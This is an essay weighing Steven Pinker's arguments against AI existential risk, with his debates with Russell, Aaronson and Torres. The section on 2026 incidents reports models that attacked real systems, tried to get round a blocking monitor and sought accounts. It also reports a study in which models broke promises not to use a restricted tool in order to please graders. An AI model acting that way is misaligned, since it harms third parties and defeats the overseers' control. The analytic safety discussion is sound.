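# Steven Pinker's arguments against superintelligence and AI doom

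## The case made in "Enlightenment Now" and "Possible Minds"

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University, is a prominent critic of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. He made his case in brief pieces in 2014 and 2015, at more length in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and again in a 2019 essay for the collection *Possible Minds*. He has since defended it against the computer scientists Stuart Russell, in 2020, and Scott Aaronson, in 2022, and in the autumn of 2026 he exchanged open letters about it with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker doubts that the notion of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, is even coherent. He also rejects AI doom, the claim that the risk of advanced AI exterminating or permanently disempowering humanity is high enough to demand drastic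 action, as both mistaken and harmful.

Pinker received his doctorate in experimental psychology from Harvard in 1979 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1982 to 2003, according to the introduction to Vorda and Vorda's interview with him, *A New Enlightenment*. Much of his thinking about AI comes from the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing, which brains do and other hardware could do too. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explains that knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that systematically match states of the world, and that reasoning consists of physical operations that transform those patterns while preserving the match. Purpose consists of control, in which a system compares the present state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference,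 as a thermostat does with room temperature.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) granted that an artificial information processor could in principle match and surpass the human mind, though he doubted that anyone would ever find it worth the money to build one. The theory also separates reasoning from purpose, and most of his arguments about AI risk start from that distinction.

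### The argument Pinker opposes

Pinker entered the dispute on the website Edge.org in November 2014. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) had compared the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to a religious myth, and the site's editor invited others to comment. Pinker and Russell both did. Russell's comment contains probably the best short version of the opposing argument, and AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces its core.

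A machine may be very good at choosing actions that tend to achieve its goal, but people have to specify that goal, and they will probably get it slightly wrong because human values are very hard to pin down. Russell pointed out that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the goal depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible even though the machine has done what they asked. A capable machine will also tend to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

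Two claims from this literature matter for judging Pinker's case. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to the Edge commenters within days. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) describes a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi. The machine has a reason to turn everything within reach into hardware, because more hardware means more digits. It also has a reason to get rid of people, even though it doesn't dislike them, because they might bomb it or build a rival to it. And it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, since a machine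 with some other goal will compute fewer digits.

The argument has two weak points: it assumes that the pi machine has a single goal with no stopping point, and that the machine can defeat everyone who would try to stop it. Pinker addresses both assumptions, but he starts with a different point.

### Intelligence and the urge to dominate

In the 2014 comment, Pinker charged that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". A year later he added that the prophets of doom never seem to imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate or dominate. Intelligence, he says, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined our reasoning with drives to beat rivals and accumulate resources.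 Engineers who design a mind from scratch have no need to include those drives. In the book's version, also adapted for Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he suggests that an AI could just as well resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, blobby altruists who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker's argument that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance works well against the plot of *The Terminator*, but not against Russell. If goals are independent of intelligence, then the orthogonality thesis is true, and MIRI welcomed Pinker's agreement on that point. The danger MIRI had in mind comes from the sub-goals a machine adopts to achieve its main goal, and these can arise in a machine that calculates pi and has no drive to dominate.

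For years Pinker did not answer the argument from instrumental convergence. In 2015 he asked whether an AI would disable its safeguards and replied, "Why would it want to?" Instrumental convergence is an answer to that question, since a safeguard can keep a machine from achieving its goal. After the book came out, he discussed the matter with the AI researcher Lex Fridman in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steven Pinker*. He considered an AI whose designers tell it to maximise its own power source, and called this "a pretty stupid goal to give an autonomous system". It is, but the claim was that a system would adopt this goal without being given it.

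Pinker had apparently heard the difference between final and instrumental goals explained. On 19 October 2017 he opened a workshop on AI at the European Parliament (STOA, 2018). In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls explaining the difference there, only minutes before Pinker repeated the argument that ignores it. This is an opponent's account, and it was probably too late by then to change *Enlightenment Now*, which was due out in early 2018. But Pinker's 2019 essay in *Possible Minds* repeats the passage almost word for word.

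To answer this point, Pinker would have to show that resources and continued operation are of little use for most goals, that the AI systems people actually build will not pursue goals in this open-ended way, or that they will lack the power to do so. The first looks hopeless. His other arguments make most sense as attempts to show the second or third.

### Limits on what an AI could know and do

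Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. He objects to treating it as a potion, of which animals have a little, humans more and a future AI more still. For example, people can find food, win friends and bring up children, and computers can simulate the climate and sort millions of accounting records. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask when an AI will exceed the human level, and he also doubts the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do.

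Pinker argues that believers in AGI have confused it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real intelligence has to learn by forming explanations and testing them, one domain after another. In 2019 he adds that the speed of this work depends on events in the physical world, which faster chips will not speed up, and that even the whole internet holds only a finite amount of data.

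Much of this is right, and it counts against anyone who expects an AI to deduce how the world works by reasoning alone within hours of being turned on. But Russell's argument requires only a machine that can out-plan the people who would like to stop it, which takes far less than omniscience, and nothing Pinker says about knowledge shows that its limits are anywhere near the human level. Pinker and Aaronson argued in 2022 about whether general problem-solving ability exists and can grow with more computing power.

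In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI", an idea he considered commercially dubious and barely coherent. His claim that there were no projects was false when he wrote it. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2019) reported at least 45, including one at Harvard, and quoted the risk researcher Seth Baum, who had used Pinker's sentence as an example of misinformation about superintelligence. Of these claims, Pinker's 2019 essay in *Possible Minds* repeats only the doubt about coherence.

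Pinker's claims about the systems of the day were better supported. He wrote in 2019 that AI worked on problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, gigantic training sets, an immediate and precise measure of success and a stable environment, and only where the task required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. In his account, each program was an idiot savant. One that wrote captions for photographs described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. This was a fair description in 2019, but large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since made it obsolete. A single model now writes software, translates and proves theorems.

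Pinker's remarks about hype were never much of an argument about risk. In 2014, MIRI said it expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did, and the scientists in the survey it cited gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of it. MIRI argued for starting safety work early because of how long that work would take. Pinker's remarks do count against people who promised AGI within a few years, though on present evidence their forecasts were more accurate than his.

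Pinker argues that an AI that tried to seize power "would remain an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself it would need faster processors, and he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on what making them requires: fabrication plants, huge amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, airlocks and filters. The AI would need its victims to build all of this. One can still imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, always on and tamper-proof, but Pinker's answer is simply not to build one.

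Naam's point is a good argument against an overnight takeover, but it is weaker over longer periods. *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (Aaronson, 2018) imagines a mammoth that looks over the first humans and reasons that cleverness is only one factor among many, and that mammoths are much bigger. The mammoth was right in the short run. A machine could also get human cooperation more easily than the image of a vat suggests, because people will cooperate for money, by mistake, or because the machine is useful to them. Russell noted in 2014 that a capable system could reach billions of screens and most of our infrastructure through the internet.

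### The "self-refuting" catastrophe

Pinker knows that the more serious version of the worry is the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, which doesn't require an AI to rebel. He calls it the value-alignment problem and traces it to the stories of King Midas and the genie. In modern versions, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, one told to make paper clips turns all reachable matter into paper clips, and one asked for human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

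Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because, he says, they depend on two premises that each pair genius with stupidity. The first is that people are "so gifted that they can design an omniscient and omnipotent AI" and yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" before testing how it works. The second is that the AI could "figure out how to transmute elements and rewire brains" and yet be "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself, not extras that engineers might forget to install. A robot that is told to kill the light and responds by shooting it, he adds, exists only in television comedy.

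The argument fails because its premise about the machine conflicts with Pinker's own claim that motivation is separate from intelligence, as Aaronson noticed. Pinker has insisted that goals do not come with knowledge. An AI could therefore understand perfectly well that nobody wanted the town flooded and still not act on that knowledge, just as many clever people understand what others want of them and do something else.

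Pinker's best reply is on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he argues that an autonomous car driving to the airport will not mow down people and trees to take a shorter route, because an intelligent system by definition trades off several constraints. He calls a machine that pursued one aim and ignored everything else a case of "artificial stupidity". But refusing to call such a machine intelligent would not make it less skilful. The car stays on the road because engineers managed to give it the right constraints, which is an easy case of the alignment problem. Later events have supported Pinker on language, since large language models seldom misread orders the way his comedy robot does. That addresses the worry about literal-mindedness but not the question of what the system is trying to do.

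Pinker's objection to the premise about people is stronger, since nobody competent would give an untested machine control of everything. But the argument he opposes does not require the machine to be omnipotent or to be given control all at once, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until testing ended. People have also built dangerous things before. Aaronson's example is nuclear weapons, which their inventors built for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He adds that AI consists of code that anyone can copy, and that a single case would be enough.

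### Safety culture and the harm in talk of doom

Pinker's 2019 essay in "Possible Minds" responds to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Wiener feared what machines might do, but he also held that a healthy society corrects itself through laws, norms and open argument. Pinker uses the second idea to answer the first. He argues that freedom of speech has depended on institutions and hardly at all on technology, since heretics were condemned in autos-da-fé when people still wrote with quills. He expects the effects of AI to depend on institutions in the same way. His argument also relies a good deal on engineers, and he trusts them. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, and Pinker thinks tech prophets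 ignore this decline.

The figure is impressive, but the process behind it depended on accidents. Governments and engineers counted the dead, worked out the causes and changed the designs. This method works as long as someone survives each failure to learn from it. Pinker answered in 2015 that AI progress is so slow that there will be "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations". His argument therefore depends on slow progress and on small early failures that resemble the large later ones. Russell gave Pinker his own answer about safety culture in 2020.

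Pinker believes that warnings of doom are themselves harmful. In a newspaper adaptation of the chapter, he recalls that fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Saddam Hussein's supposed nuclear weapons was used to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He also argues that people can worry about only so much, so worrying about exotic dangers leaves less concern for climate change and nuclear war, which deserve it. He considers fatalism the worst effect, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most of the respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that we should concentrate on looking after ourselves and those we love.

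The two historical cases show that a false alarm can kill. Both were alarms about an enemy's weapons, however, to which the frightened party responded with weapons, and most people who warn about AI are asking for restraint. A false alarm of that kind would cost delay. The survey shows that gloom and fatalism go together without showing that warnings produce either. And Pinker's own list of global problems that the world has dealt with includes the ozone hole, which nobody would have dealt with if scientists had kept quiet about it. He concedes that emotions are beside the point "if the risks are real", so this argument cannot stand without the others. (He adds that probabilities for unprecedented disasters only report somebody's confidence, an objection he pressed much harder in 2026.)

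His favourite precedent is the Y2K bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. In 2015 he had already written that runaway AI was closer to Y2K than to the Manhattan Project. The world spent a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Pinker, who was in New Zealand for the first midnight, phoned his family to report that nothing had happened, and the programmers claimed the credit. Torres's rebuttal, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, compares this account with Pinker's source, a *New York Times* article and its accompanying video. The article describes much of the alarm as overblown but some concerns as legitimate. The video cites a Senate report which found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. Pinker left that out, but his best evidence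 is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble, and Torres has no real answer to it. Y2K seems to have been a real fault that people greatly exaggerated. It is unclear how much that tells us about AI, since anyone could inspect the faulty line of code.

### Torres's critique and Pinker's reply

Torres accused Pinker of bad scholarship on nearly every page of the chapter: straw men, quotations out of context, and a false picture of the people who study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Pinker answered within days, in an email he agreed to make public. He wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of the AI threat, had offered no defence against his actual arguments, and had used the word "denialism" to steal some authority from climate science. He did acknowledge correcting the name of the Centre for the Study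 of Existential Risk.

Torres's charge that Pinker attacks straw men is half right. Torres says that no serious expert fears a robot uprising, and Pinker spends a lot of effort on one, but he also discusses the alignment problem separately. Torres has the stronger argument about pessimism. Pinker presents the fear of AI as another product of cultural gloom, but many of the people who hold it, including Bostrom, are extravagant enthusiasts for technology who worry about extinction because they expect so much from the future. Pinker replied that he has no interest in weighing one science-fiction fantasy against another. That may be sensible, but it doesn't support his explanation of why such people are afraid.

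The quotation that caused the most trouble was Eric Zencey's remark that "there is seduction in apocalyptic thinking", since life in the Last Days takes on historical meaning. Zencey told Torres by email that the words were "accurate but taken completely out of context". They come from a 1988 essay about his own earlier hope that industrial society would give way to something better, and he resented their use to suggest that he saw no ecological catastrophe coming. Torres concluded that Pinker's source, an article in the magazine *Reason*, had reversed Zencey's meaning. Pinker replied that he had also corresponded with Zencey, who agreed that he had cautioned against the narcissistic appeal of apocalyptic thinking and added that this appeal doesn't make such thinking wrong.

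The two accounts hardly conflict. Zencey did mean to warn about a temptation, so "the opposite" is too strong, and Pinker's observation is fair. But Pinker placed it directly after describing televangelists and men with sandwich boards, so readers will naturally assume Zencey thinks the warnings are empty, which was Zencey's complaint. Pinker also took the line from a secondary source and called Zencey an engineer, when he was a political economist.

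His mistake about Russell matters more. The book lists Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe, which Russell told Torres was "an incorrect characterization". Pinker defended the listing by pointing out that Russell gives five reasons for optimism in the article at issue. But Russell also writes there that misaligned values in a sufficiently capable machine could lead to species-ending problems, and his five reasons support the view that research on the alignment problem can succeed. Pinker took them as proof that the fears were ill-conceived to begin with, because engineers would put the safeguards in anyway.

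## The 2020 discussion with Stuart Russell about goals and safety

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whom Pinker had wrongly listed among the sceptics, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, criticised Pinker by name that October. The two men then talked for nearly two hours on a podcast in June 2020, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). (The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.)

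Russell criticized what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He traced this approach to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and never about ends; a doctor, for example, does not ask whether to heal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice takes an agent's preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Control engineers likewise start from a cost function, and statisticians from a loss function. Nobody in these fields explains where the objective comes from or what to do if it is wrong.

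Pinker agreed with Russell that reason cannot supply its own goals, and called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for a point David Hume had already made. From this premise, Pinker argued that an intelligent machine need not seek power, while Russell argued that its goals need not match people's.

### Whether a machine needs a drive for power

Pinker first rejected the idea that any intelligent system will want to dominate, on the same grounds as in his book. Russell did not defend it, and said he knew of no serious thinker about existential risk who held that view. His own claim, which he had made in 2019, was that a machine will acquire such aims anyway, "as subgoals of any objective we do build in".

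Pinker had not addressed the argument from instrumental convergence in the book, but this time he called it fallacious. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee stings to defend its colony even though the sting kills it. He concluded that an intelligent system does not, by definition, have to maximise its own survival.

That is right, but Russell's claim was different. He argued that a system will protect itself as far as survival serves its goal. The phone has no plan that its destruction would interrupt, and the bee comes closer to supporting Russell, because it dies where its death serves the colony. Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch at a penalty of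 *c*, its expected score is 1 − *c*. Even without any fear of death, the machine does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

The calculation assumes that the machine knows about the switch, can disable it, and has nothing in its objective that counts against doing so. Pinker could have challenged these assumptions more. He remarked that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down. This is a fair point about the market, since manufacturers have good reason to remove any resistance they can see.

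### One goal or a thousand

Pinker considered accidental harm the more common scenario, and he repeated his objection that it has brilliant designers and machines making idiotic blunders. He argued that even the stupid artefacts we live with have more than one goal. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He granted that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be a menace, but said it would also be "self-evidently unintelligent".

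Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. He argued that however many goals a designer writes down, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the danger is that this ranking differs from ours. An objective with a thousand terms may leave out a million others that nobody thought of. Lists of human values never mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Pinker seemed to use "intelligence" to mean behaving as we would wish, so Russell suggested dropping the word and asking how to build something that behaves that way.

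The dam in Pinker's 2019 essay is a good case for comparing the two views. If the controller's score is −(*h* − *h*\*)², where *h* is the water level and *h*\* is the level the operators want, the best move after heavy rain may be to open the gates all the way, even if this floods the town downstream, because the formula doesn't include the town. Pinker would say that no competent engineer would connect this controller to the gates without first testing it and adding a heavy penalty for flooding the town. Russell would reply that each added penalty covers only a harm that somebody has thought of. With the town protected, the controller may flood the farmland on the other bank. If the farmland is protected too, it may run the river just below flood height for weeks and wash the banks away.

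For a real dam, Pinker has the better argument. The controller can only move gates, the engineers know the river, and fairly few things can go wrong. Russell's worry becomes serious when the controller has more ways to act. If it could alter the readings from its own sensor, for example, it could earn a perfect score without touching the gates. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how wide a range of actions people will allow these systems. Pinker came close to saying so when he objected to machines that may pursue generic goals by any means, "as opposed to building tools that solve specific problems". This is sensible advice, and Russell would have much less to worry about if everyone followed it.

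### Testing, and the case of click-through

Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell agreed, but he doubted that tests could give much confidence. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of sums without finding the fault in its arithmetic. A chip is also easier to test than a powerful AI, since engineers only have to check that its output is correct. To test a powerful AI, they would have to simulate the world and every way the system could use it.

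Pinker replied that this difficulty would also limit the machine. If people are too chaotic for engineers to predict every failure, they are also too chaotic for a machine to outwit reliably, and a machine would still have to learn about the physical world by slow experiment. This is one of his better arguments, and it weakens stories in which every step of the machine's plan works flawlessly. But the testers have to rule out all the serious failures, while the machine needs only one plan that works. A machine that misjudges the world can also do a great deal of damage by mistake.

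Russell's best evidence that competent people give powerful systems the wrong goal came from social media. He described an exchange with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who worked at Facebook. LeCun had told him there was no real risk, because only a very stupid person would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant an objective like maximising click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective.

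Russell told this story in his closing remarks, so Pinker had no chance to respond. The story seriously weakens the claim that nobody would be so foolish. Pinker could have pointed out that Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective, which is how he expects feedback to work. Russell also claimed that these algorithms learn to manipulate people's preferences, which needs evidence that he didn't give in the discussion. He used an older example too, from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which compares the fossil fuel industry to a machine that maximises profit and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That seems right, though Russell's complaint was about objectives that leave out this kind of damage.

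### A machine that knows it doesn't know

Russell proposes that the machine should aim at what people want, while remaining uncertain what that is, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. The off switch example shows why this might help. In a simple case, the machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the people it serves. If it goes ahead regardless, its expected score is 0. If it leaves a person free to stop it, and the person does so only when the plan is bad, its expected score is ½, so it does better with a working switch. This advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the person is a poor judge.

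Russell himself pointed out another weakness, which is that human preferences change and might be easier for a machine to change than to satisfy. Any helpful system will influence people somewhat, and he admitted that nobody knows which influences are acceptable.

Pinker doubted that anyone needed such a design, because he saw no reason to build a general goal-driven system and thought one would probably be full of errors and stupidities. He didn't dispute that the design could work.

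### What a culture of safety consists of

In 2019, Russell found it strange that Pinker relied on the safety culture of advanced societies, which had also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. When such a culture works, he wrote, it consists of "people pointing to possible failure modes and finding ways to prevent them". On the podcast, he added that trying to solve the problem without mentioning it was more like the culture of the party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing was wrong.

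Pinker said he supported the engineer's habit of anticipating failures, and he conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. But he rejected the word "existential" because he saw speculating about how the species might end as different from finding out how a product fails. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is just called building bridges. The remark is apt, but it describes a field in which engineers already know how bridges fail.

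Pinker and Russell both used nuclear power as a warning. Pinker argued that exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy, and that the same could happen with AI. Russell blamed the accidents instead, and argued that people who wanted the benefits of AI should be the first to worry about its risks. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the fear followed real accidents, even if it grew out of proportion to them.

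Pinker also attacked the reasoning that multiplies a minute probability of extinction by a practically infinite loss. By that method, he said, we should be preparing for toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether he would feel the same if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Pinker's objection is sound, but it applies to other people. Russell's case rested on a known flaw in the way engineers design AI, and he didn't think destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, because there would probably be early warnings and people would act on them. (NDTV's *Significant Chance Of Causing Human Extinction* has him in a much darker mood about the unchecked development of AGI.)

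Pinker and Russell made similar forecasts. Russell compared them to two people who both expect sunshine tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it. They also agreed that AI could bring enormous benefits, and that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was reaching its limits. Russell said he just smiled when people proposed to reach superhuman intelligence by scaling up such systems a thousandfold. They were equally wrong about those limits, but the error weakens Pinker's case more, because his confidence depended partly on slow progress, while Russell's argument about objectives doesn't depend on how the machine learns.

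### What AI systems did in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were testing agents that work on a computer for many hours without supervision. That September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four cases where its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises with fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

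Anthropic judged that the models had pursued the task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. For the most serious case, its researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

This is much closer to Russell's picture than to the robot uprising. The instructions never specified which systems were off limits, so they lacked a limit that any person would have taken for granted. One model also looked for money and accounts because its plan required them, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. In 2015 Pinker had asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. When Anthropic replayed the most serious case with a monitor that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried to get round the monitor because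 it was preventing the model from finishing its task, though it tried only simple changes.

These cases also give Pinker some support. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. In some cases the models tried to abandon the task, and one stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although it continued in most reruns. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In his 2019 essay Pinker observed that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab, and nothing in the four cases contradicts him. But they do show that a system can do harm without trying to take over, as Russell had said.

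Pinker might add that the cause was an ordinary blunder. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes this argument, and blames the company that supplied all four tests more than the models. Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's four cases also don't represent the whole industry. The evaluator METR found large-scale coordination among agents in a separate incident at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

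The evidence about testing is worse for Pinker. Anthropic audits its models before release, and the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic also trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, one with and one without exercises designed to teach it to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It released the version without the exercises because staff found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. Pinker had written that the ability to balance conflicting goals is not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, but Anthropic's engineers had part of it ready and chose to leave it out.

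A second study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why tests can mislead. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training favours whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model. To separate them, the researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers measured how much more often the first copy writes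 in that style than the second. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other one.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while deference to other authorities changed much less. They then tested a case in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

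The researchers had planted false beliefs in these unfinished models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a released product would lie. Wanting a good mark is also very different from wanting power, although the method cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The result still goes beyond Russell's 2020 worry that people would write down the wrong objective, because the model seems to have picked up an objective that nobody wrote down. That objective would also help it pass the tests Pinker relies on.

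Anthropic's repairs since then look more like the engineering Pinker describes than the redesign Russell proposes. It has removed faulty training tasks and added impossible ones that reward the model for giving up. In a simulation of the most serious case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Trial and error has made real progress here, but a model could improve on such a test either by learning caution or by learning that graders like caution. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward.

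## The 2022 exchange with Scott Aaronson about general intelligence

In June 2020 Pinker and Russell both thought deep learning was reaching its limits. Two years later, OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had made that hard to believe, although it still made mistakes no adult would make. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected these mistakes and took them as signs that the design lacked something. Scott Alexander expected the mistakes to go away with scaling, which means improving AI models by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), data and computing power.

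Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had been arguing about general intelligence by email with Pinker and three others. When Pinker wrote up his view and asked whether one of "the Scotts" would publish it, Aaronson volunteered. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) appeared on his blog Shtetl-Optimized that June and contains Pinker's essay, Aaronson's response and Pinker's answer. Aaronson was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety.

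### Pinker's definition of intelligence

Pinker thought that asking whether scaling would lead to AGI was probably a mistake, because he found the idea of general intelligence meaningless. Most definitions of AGI struck him as either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or describing a magical power to solve any problem. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For him, using information meant computing in line with the laws that govern the world, namely logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He added that there are usually several goals, which trade off against each other.

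Pinker argued that whether a strategy is intelligent depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He combined this with his earlier points that goals come from outside a system and that no system is omniscient. He concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that we should expect better and better gadgets but no superintelligence.

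The definition is a good one, but Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow from it, because he treated the number of problems as the number of problem-solvers. Ten goals and ten environments give a hundred combinations, and perhaps a hundred different best strategies, but a single system could still find good strategies for ninety of them. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on the blog, made this point using Pinker's own example. He said that the same basketball player can work out how to play under either set of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher.

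He also wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, which was wrong. Another commenter pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same theory in his 2008 doctoral thesis to define a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count for most. On this view, an agent with a higher weighted average reward across environments is more generally intelligent. The score shows that general intelligence can have a precise meaning. But Pinker could fairly say that neither the score nor AIXI tells an engineer what to build, because nobody can calculate the score exactly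 and AIXI would need unlimited computing power.

The "no free lunch" theorems, which another commenter raised, help Pinker's case more. They show that if every possible problem counts equally, no search method does better on average than any other, so there is no wonder algorithm for all conceivable worlds. But people and machines deal with only one world, and its problems have a great deal in common. Pinker's own definition lists some of what they share, since logic, causation and statistics apply to basketball as much as to chemistry.

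Pinker asked why anyone would want one system for everything, and who cares whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good babysitter. Companies have nevertheless found it worthwhile to sell one model for a huge range of jobs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives figures from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A system that comes near the top in both is hard to describe as a gadget for one goal.

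There are also large gaps between kinds of task. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software or mathematics. One Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

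Generality therefore looks like a matter of degree, and people can define a useful amount of it without invoking magic. In the comments on Pinker's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested a system that would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with remote jobs.

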